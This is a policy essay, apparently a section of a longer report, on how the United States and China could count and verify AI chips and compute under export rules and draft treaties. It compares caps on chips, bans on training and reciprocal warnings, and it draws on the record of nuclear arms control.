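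A count based on how chips are used can change long after they are installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if its owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule adds linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings.

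The rule leaves a lot of computing unrestricted. By DeepSeek's figures, 758 H100s can run about 68,000 copies of V3. They could also repeat V3's training in just under five months, if they worked as efficiently as the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for 54 days. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres. ChinaTalk adds that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects the government to clarify this. The Bureau will decide each application above the threshold case by case, so exceeding it isn't banned outright.

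The threshold also measures capacity at one time, not the total computation a customer uses. A customer who rents 7,000 H100s for a month is far above the threshold, but gets less computation (7,000 chip-months) than one who rents 700 for a year (8,400 chip-months).

Unlike the Diffusion rule, this one mentions running models as well as training them. The Bureau's examples of the danger include cyber-espionage and disinformation, which a state could carry out with many copies of a model it already had. This is the closest any of the three rules comes to treating the number of copies as a threat. But the Bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it considers them less dangerous. The exemption depends on knowing what customers do with the chips they rent, and those customers could later use the same chips for something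 else.

Besides China, the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of smuggling. Exporters don't need these licences for chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, provided they report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence. The Bureau also formally rescinded the Diffusion rule, including its validated-user scheme for data centres. American rules therefore no longer set a total for any country. They still set a ratio for each product sold to China and a threshold for each data centre or linked group that serves Chinese customers, but neither determines China's total computing power.

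### Treaties that limit training

Draft treaties on AI also tend to concentrate on training. Some include a "global compute cap", which bans developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation. The cap does not limit how many chips a state can have, so a state could have ten million and still comply.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at MIRI and think the halt MIRI favours might have to last for decades. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join, and both would sit on its governing council.

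Their draft limits the total computation used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce this, the coalition would locate the world's existing AI chips, track new ones as they left the factory and monitor how their owners used them. Any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents would be monitored.

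One objection is that these thresholds are far too low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four times the upper limit, and people all over the world have used it without a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s are a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory has, and many university departments and small companies would have to accept monitoring.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they prefer to be cautious. They also expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, better algorithms and data will make a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP more capable, perhaps much more capable. The parties could change the thresholds in negotiations or afterwards.

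The limit of 16 chips looks less arbitrary next to the limits on training. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s take 18 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and about five years to perform $10^{24}$. A site just below the threshold would therefore take far too long to complete a prohibited run. With 758 H100s, the number in the American rule of November 2026, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take about 39 days.

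None of this limits the number of copies. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI they already have, so the draft allows inference on existing models, including those whose training exceeded the new limit. Inspectors would check whether a site was training a new model or running an old one. A state that increased its monitored chips from two million to 20 million could run ten times as many copies of an existing model without breaking the limits on training. It could also run each copy for much longer on each problem, which would partly make up for the limit on training.

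The draft limits training and also prohibits research into AI algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This might slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise weaken any rule based on counting chips. The size of this effect would depend on whether the coalition also banned research into running existing models with less compute. Such research could be useful to hospitals and banks and would not obviously lead to superintelligence.

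If the draft worked as intended, the number of copies would matter more than it does now, because neither side could gain an advantage by training a better model. They would compete mainly in how many copies they could run and how long each could work. The United States is furthest ahead in this respect, with about six times as many chips by the estimates given earlier. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI technology. The United States would keep its lead in chips, however, and Chinese negotiators would probably take that into account.

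| Rule or draft | What it counts | Limit | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Chips exported to a country | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | Use of models over the internet; sales to 18 allies |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Chips of one product sold to China | Half the TPP sold in the United States | Chinese-made chips; total computing power |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies use in a data centre | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | Smaller rentals; recommender systems |
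| MIRI draft, 2025 | Computation used to train a model | $10^{24}$ FLOP, with monitoring above 16 H100s | Any number of copies of existing models |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that President Trump left for Asia on the day his administration released the November rule. He met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Straits Times' account of the agreement mentions no limit on chips or computing power. Bessent said that the agreement was unrelated to the two countries' competition over AI, and that the United States was tightening its limits on chips.

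The agreement on military decisions restricts what AI may do, regardless of how many copies a state has. A general could still use a million copies to plan an operation, as long as a person decided to launch it.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against the two sides' common understanding, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The United States can impose export rules without China's consent because American companies design most of the chips. But these rules can't limit the chips China makes for itself, and they don't limit chips used in the United States. Limiting both would require an agreement between the two governments.

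### What a cap on inference would have to specify

Suppose two sides wanted an agreement that limited how many copies of AI models each could run. Setting a maximum number of copies would not be enough, because a copy can run fast or slowly, and a large model needs much more hardware than a small one. A limit on tokens would have a similar problem, because owners would use the largest models they could to do more with each token. The limit would therefore have to apply to the hardware.

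A limit on installed chips would also have to apply to all AI chips, including those used for training. If it covered only chips used for inference, a state could build an enormous training cluster and switch it to running model copies in a crisis. Chips in storage would need a limit too, as launchers that were not deployed did under New START. Stored chips could be almost as useful as stored missiles if the state had spare electricity and buildings to put them in.

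The parties could limit either the capacity of these chips or the total computation each side performs in a year. A yearly limit would suit governments worried about research, which takes months. But a state could keep most of its chips idle and then use its whole allowance in a few weeks, so a limit on capacity makes more sense if the main worry is a sudden attack.

A treaty that limits chips also has to specify which country each chip counts toward. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company. The chips would count toward Malaysia's total if the treaty counted by location, the United States' total if it counted by ownership, and China's total if it counted by use. American rules have used all three methods for different purposes. Counting by use best shows who benefits in peacetime, but it requires up-to-date information about customers.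 Counting by location is easier to verify by inspection, and it shows which government could seize the chips in a war.

Counting chips by location would favour a country with many allies. If every state had its own ceiling, American companies could reach the American one and then build in Britain, Japan and 16 other friendly countries. Chinese companies would have fewer friendly countries to build in. The parties might have to count each side together with its allies, or limit how much computing power companies could own abroad, as the 25 per cent rule did.

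They would also have to decide which chips are too slow to count and which sites are too small. A high threshold spares small companies from inspections but makes it easier to hide a large stock by splitting it up. If sites with up to 750 H100s went uncounted, a state could keep 100,000 of them outside the count by spreading them over 134 sites. If the limit were 16 per site, it would need 6,250 sites, and somebody would probably notice. Gaming computers and phones can also run small models, but counting them would be impractical.

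Exempting chips for harmless uses, such as those in hospitals and online shops, would create a reserve outside the limit. A recommender system's chips, for example, can run copies of a language model if they have enough memory. It would be safer to include these chips and set a higher ceiling. The treaty would need limits on both total memory bandwidth and total TPP, and a timetable for revising them as software became more efficient.

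### Equal ceilings, fixed ratios and a freeze

The hardest question would be how many chips each side would be allowed. If the five largest American owners have 12 million H100-equivalents and China has two million, equal ceilings of five million would require the Americans to shut down seven million while letting China more than double its stock. The US government would be unlikely to accept this unless it thought AI was dangerous enough to justify the cut, or got something large in return.

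Equal ceilings of 12 million would be easier for Washington to accept, since nobody would have to scrap anything. But at first they would restrain only the United States. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, and if he is right, its companies could not reach 12 million for a long time without buying American chips. China would probably ask the United States to relax its export controls, and American officials would have to decide whether to help a rival reach parity.

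A fixed ratio of six to one would preserve the American lead. Whether it would be bad for China depends on what would happen without it. In the forecast that Anthropic cites, the United States would have 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if American controls tightened, so six to one would be better for China. But if Chinese leaders expect their own factories to catch up, the same ratio would deny them computing power they would otherwise have. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach when each side is a little pessimistic about its own industry, though both governments have tended to be optimistic.

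A freeze would keep the ratio at six to one and stop both sides' chip stocks from growing. It is the simplest design to write down, but it also creates the strongest incentive to cheat before it starts, because once negotiations looked serious, each side would have a reason to install as many chips as possible before the freeze date. The parties could choose a date in the past, but then they would need reliable records of what each side owned on that date.

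A freeze that applied to everyone would hurt other countries. India and Brazil have few chips and would have to rent computing power from the countries that already had it. The uniform allocations in the Diffusion rule would have been better for them, since each could have imported 50,000 H100s. Companies that already owned data centres would benefit from a freeze, because customers competing for a fixed supply would push up rents. Nvidia would lose most of its sales, keeping only those that replaced old chips.

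Equal numbers of chips would also not mean equal numbers of copies, as long as American software was more efficient. The two governments could therefore make a deal in which China accepted monitored limits on training, preserving an American lead in models, and the United States accepted a ceiling on chips that reduced its lead in copies. Each would be giving up the kind of competition in which it had more to gain, so each would want to be sure that the other was complying.

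## Whether installed compute can be counted and its use checked

Neither the United States nor China would give up chips unless it could check that the other was doing the same. Inspectors need different information depending on what the agreement limits. A cap on installed compute only requires them to count chips. A ban on large training runs also requires them to know whether the chips are training models or running them. A limit on how widely a state uses a particular model would require them to know which model every chip is running, and in how many copies.

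Each of these tasks is harder than the one before. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, states that it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and inference. It adds that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models.

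A party could cheat by misusing chips it has declared or by keeping *undeclared compute*, meaning chips it has not reported. Inspectors have to cover both, because a cheat will choose whichever they check less well, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND.

### Counting chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complicated.

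Inspectors could therefore pick a random sample from the factory's list of new chips and check whether those chips are in the data centres where they are supposed to be. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of finding that some are missing.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 will reveal this 95 per cent of the time. If 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of detection.

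This works only if the hidden chips are on the list, because inspectors who sampled a party's own declaration would never come across a chip the party had left out. The count is therefore weakest for chips installed before the agreement and for chips from factories that inspectors can't enter, which might at first include China's.

Epoch AI puts the world total of installed AI chips at 20.2 million. It traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving roughly a million, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest secret stock, and it is very unlikely that one owner has all of it.

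Finding the owner of a chip is also easier than finding the chip. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large ones. Governments could do better because they can demand sales and inventory records. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, expect that even secret government programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could check a sample of the sales records without seeing the rest.

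Satellites can help find large computing sites by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of around 2,000 square metres, but they need a row of cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one. A thousand H100s need only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have. A hundred fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

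Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Their estimate that satellites can detect sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government could also disguise a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

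Electricity records have similar limits, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts.

Future chips could help by reporting their location. Several servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this method requires no visits and can reveal only a chip's general location. But it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from a computer somewhere else.

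The owner of a hidden chip could also disconnect it so that it never answered. To prevent this, manufacturers would have to make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. If the owner missed an update, which might be due every three months, the second processor would block the chip.

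Experts disagree about whether such devices could withstand a determined government. The UN Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device in 2020. If someone found an irreparable flaw after installation, replacing 4 million H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion.

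Interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its Gemini model. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them reported it. For a team of 20, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Teams that small may become realistic as AI takes over more of the engineering.

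### Telling training from inference

Chips usually run closer to their top speed in training than in inference, so an inspector could attach power meters to the chips to tell the two apart. Scher and Thiergart give illustrative figures of 40 per cent of peak speed for training and 20 per cent for inference. But a government could disguise its training by slowing it to 20 per cent. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which the government might consider a minor drawback.

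Limits on the connections between chips are harder to get around. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas chips running a language model send out little except text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside.

At the rate DeepSeek reported, 128 chips generate about 240,000 tokens, or roughly one megabyte of text, per second. One full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200,000 megabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one megabyte per second would take more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. A real limit would have to be looser to allow for the documents and images that users send in, but the gap is large enough for that.

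There are still ways around it. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange corrections less often. A group of 128 H100s could also train a model by itself, although at 40 per cent of its peak speed it would take over seven months to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP.

A more serious difficulty is that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. A government might use its declared chips to generate the attempted solutions, which would look like ordinary use of the model, and do the rest of the training at a smaller hidden site.

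Inspectors also need to account for everything a declared data centre does. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators declare each large job in a form that protects their secrets. Inspectors would then re-run random parts of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and use power readings to check that the declared jobs explain all of the chips' activity.

These measurements have margins of error. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work of 10 million chips, the other 1 per cent equals the work of 100,000 chips running all year. A party could therefore cheat on that scale without hiding any chips. It could also combine some unexplained work in declared buildings with a small hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each kind of cheating, perhaps by half, so that two small violations can't add up to a large one.

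The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a complete shutdown is reliable when everything else fails. But it would be extremely expensive for a country whose businesses relied on those chips, so governments would want better methods before they signed.

### Knowing which model runs, and in how many copies

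Scher and Thiergart explain that to monitor how a state uses a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy and apply the same checks to all of them. A state could evade the rule with a single unmonitored site.

Copies are easy to spread out because they don't have to run in the same building. At DeepSeek's rate, a shipping container with 100 H100s could run up to 9,000 copies of V3, though probably somewhat fewer, because large models run more efficiently across more chips. Small models can run on a laptop. An inspector counting copies would have to include even a lone container, which an inspector looking for a large training run could ignore.

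Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to guard the model file so closely that it never leaves a few monitored data centres. Inspectors would then know that every copy was in one of those centres. They estimate this would take one to five years to develop, and the security would have to stop the host government's officials as well as foreign spies. They also mention a more speculative method, in which a central data centre performs a small but essential part of the model's calculation, so that no copy elsewhere can produce a token without it.

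The devices Petrie and colleagues propose could encrypt a model file so that only approved chips could open it. A state could then show that a civilian model was running only in known civilian data centres. None of these methods works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

An inspector who knows which model is running in a monitored building may still not know what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart point out that a model will look very similar from the outside whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for uses that occupy thousands of chips for months, and they warn that small deployments could go undetected within the error margins of power sensors. Security features inside the chips, or devices that read the data passing between them, might detect these deployments, but neither is ready.

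A cap on installed compute avoids most of these problems. Inspectors who know how many chips a state has can estimate the largest number of copies it could run, without learning what the chips are doing. They also don't need access to model files, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. For an agreement meant to limit numbers, counting chips is therefore much more practical than trying to count copies.

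### How much cheating an agreement can tolerate

No inspection system can detect all cheating, so negotiators have to decide how much it must detect. The American negotiator Paul Nitze gave the usual answer in 1988, that verification is good enough if it would reveal a *militarily significant* violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheat any benefit.

Like this standard, the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard for nuclear material combines a quantity with a deadline. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for one weapon within a month if the material is nearly ready to use, and within a year if it still needs a lot of processing.

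Baker, who later worked on the RAND paper, reviewed the record of nuclear verification in 2023. The strongest systems, including those of START I and New START, had no known major failures, though undetected violations would not appear in the record. An earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons did worse. Its inspectors concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, and governments strengthened the system afterwards.

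A chip count that relied on declarations would have the same weakness. It might be worse, because chips don't give off radiation that makes them easier to track, as uranium and plutonium do. But Baker thinks that with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying AI agreements would be no harder than those governments managed in the nuclear case. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre.

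For a ban on training, the quantity and the deadline are easy to connect. Suppose a prohibited run takes $F$ operations, each chip performs $r$ operations per second at its peak and works at a share $u$ of that speed, and inspectors take time $T$ to find the site. The number of hidden chips that could finish the run first is

$$N = \frac{F}{r\,u\,T}$$

With H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, this gives:

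| Size of the training run | Hidden chips needed if detection takes 100 days | Hidden chips needed if detection takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 290 | 80 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2,900 | 790 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 29,000 | 7,900 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 145,000 | 40,000 |

A ban on training runs above $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP might be enforceable with satellites, which can find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has disguised them. A ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would depend on finding a few hundred chips, which would fit in three shipping containers. Faster inspections would help, but even if inspectors found every site within ten days, 2,900 chips could complete a $10^{24}$ FLOP run in that time.

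### One hidden chip for every hundred declared

Suppose an agreement is meant to limit how many model copies each side can run, and one party declares 10 million H100-equivalents but hides another 100,000. By DeepSeek's figures, that party could run up to 900 million copies of V3 on the declared chips and 9 million on the hidden ones. The extra 1 per cent seems unlikely to decide any contest.

If the agreement bans large training runs instead, the same chips are a serious problem. At 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they could perform

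$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, one of the leading models of 2025. The hidden chips could do 70 per cent of that in 100 days and all of it in 145. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better methods reduce the training computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a year after Grok 4, the hidden chips could train an equally good model in about 48 days. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly reduction, which would shorten the time to about 24 days.

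Hidden chips matter more if the agreement bans training than if it allows it. If training is allowed, the party can train a much larger model on its declared chips, so the hidden ones add nothing it couldn't do openly. Under a training ban, its rival has to keep using existing models, and the hidden chips could produce a better model than any the rival has.

Someone who thinks numbers decide the advantage might say that this hidden model would still be of limited use. The hidden chips could run only about 1 per cent as many copies of it as a rival with 10 million chips could run of a similar-sized older model. The party would need its declared chips to use the new model throughout its economy or armed forces.

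That reply works only if inspectors can tell which model the declared chips are running. If they can't, the party can load the new model onto all 10 million chips as soon as the training ends, and its disadvantage in numbers disappears. To enforce a ban on training that still allowed people to use existing models, inspectors would therefore need to identify models as well as recognise training.

Someone who thinks AI advantage depends on model quality rather than the number of copies would add that 9 million copies may be more than enough, since a few might be able to find a way into a rival's command network or help design a weapon. The party could also use the hidden model to develop its successor on the same chips, without anyone else knowing that either model existed.

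The hidden project would still be hard to carry out. At \$30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost \$3 billion. In a single building they would draw about 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which satellites start to detect sites reliably. The party could instead split them among 20 linked sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think advances in distributed training could let sites of this size do a large training run together. But 20 sites would need more builders, cables and electricity connections, and more people who might talk.

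The engineers would also have to get the run right with few experiments. OpenAI's use of its chips suggests that experiments can take far more computing power than the final run. If 100,000 chips had to cover the experiments as well, the work would take far longer than 100 days. The party could shorten the project by disguising some experiments as permitted work in its declared data centres, or by stealing methods from someone else.

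Today's uncertainty is larger than the error in this example. If one party somehow owned all of the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider untraced, and each was as fast as an H100, it could match Grok 4's training in about two weeks. Under a cap of 10 million chips, the same chips would increase the number of model copies it could run by 10 per cent. Negotiators might accept that error in a cap, particularly if they expected to trace more of the chips later, but it would be much too large for a ban on training.

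If the United States and China combined a ceiling on chips with limits on training, inspections would have to meet the stricter of the two standards. Each government could be fairly confident about how many copies the other could run and still worry about a hidden model.

### Warning each other about training runs

Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a more modest agreement in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. The United States and China would each promise to declare any training run above a certain size before it starts, and to let monitors follow it. Both could still train models of any size. This *reciprocal warning* is meant to make it less likely that either side suddenly faces a much better model than it expected.

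Hidden chips would matter less under this agreement than under a ban. The party with 100,000 hidden chips could still train a model secretly, but its rival could use millions of declared chips to train a larger one. The secret model would be a shock only if its developers had found a much better method.

Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible if neither side is sure that a temporary lead would last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn anyone. He also points out that monitors have to discover a prohibited run before the developer has trained and copied the model, because a later report would be "information, not a warning".

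Reciprocal warning would also miss some increases in ability. Daley notes that inference scaling can give a model new abilities without a new training run, so a state would have nothing to declare. It could suddenly switch millions of chips from civilian work to long reasoning on military problems and still comply fully. A count of installed chips would at least show the other side that this was possible.

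Daley worries mainly that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where a country is short of computing power and how quickly it could mobilise. The inspected party therefore restricts what inspectors see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

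He suggests designing each check so that the inspected party can confirm exactly what information left the building. A chip count should meet this standard fairly well. The number and location of chips are sensitive, but much less so than a model's file or training method.

Governments make a political decision about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev would accept three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley says neither number came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement might similarly cover the largest data centres and leave out the small ones.

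### What governments have accepted before

At a workshop run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure how strict past arms control agreements were. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify*, gives each of 31 agreements a score out of 100. An agreement scored higher if, for example, it used more verification methods, gave inspectors deeper access or made inspections automatic.

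| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored very low, even though biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains such exceptions better than the weapons' danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict inspections because each had the same reasons to demand them and the same ability to carry them out. Agreements among many countries tended to be weaker.

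The scores are only a rough guide. The researchers chose how much weight to give each feature, and they did most of the work in two days. They scored the provisions of each agreement, not how well it caught cheats.

A large data centre is fixed and visible, like a missile silo, so counting chips is closer to the problem that START I solved. Checking what the chips do is closer to the problem that the Biological Weapons Convention left unsolved, because an owner can use the same chips for shopping recommendations or cyberattacks, much as the owner of a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

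Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting requirements than on deep access to models and training data. An agreement between the United States and China might be stricter, since it would have only two main parties. But many of the chips are in other countries, whose governments would also have to admit inspectors. The two sides' interests are also less alike than those of the Cold War superpowers, because one side has about six times as many chips as the other.

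Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Governments could similarly begin with a shared register of new AI chips and occasional visits to the largest data centres, then add older chips and smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start tracking chips before there is an agreement to enforce, because inspectors may later have to search for any chip sold without a record.
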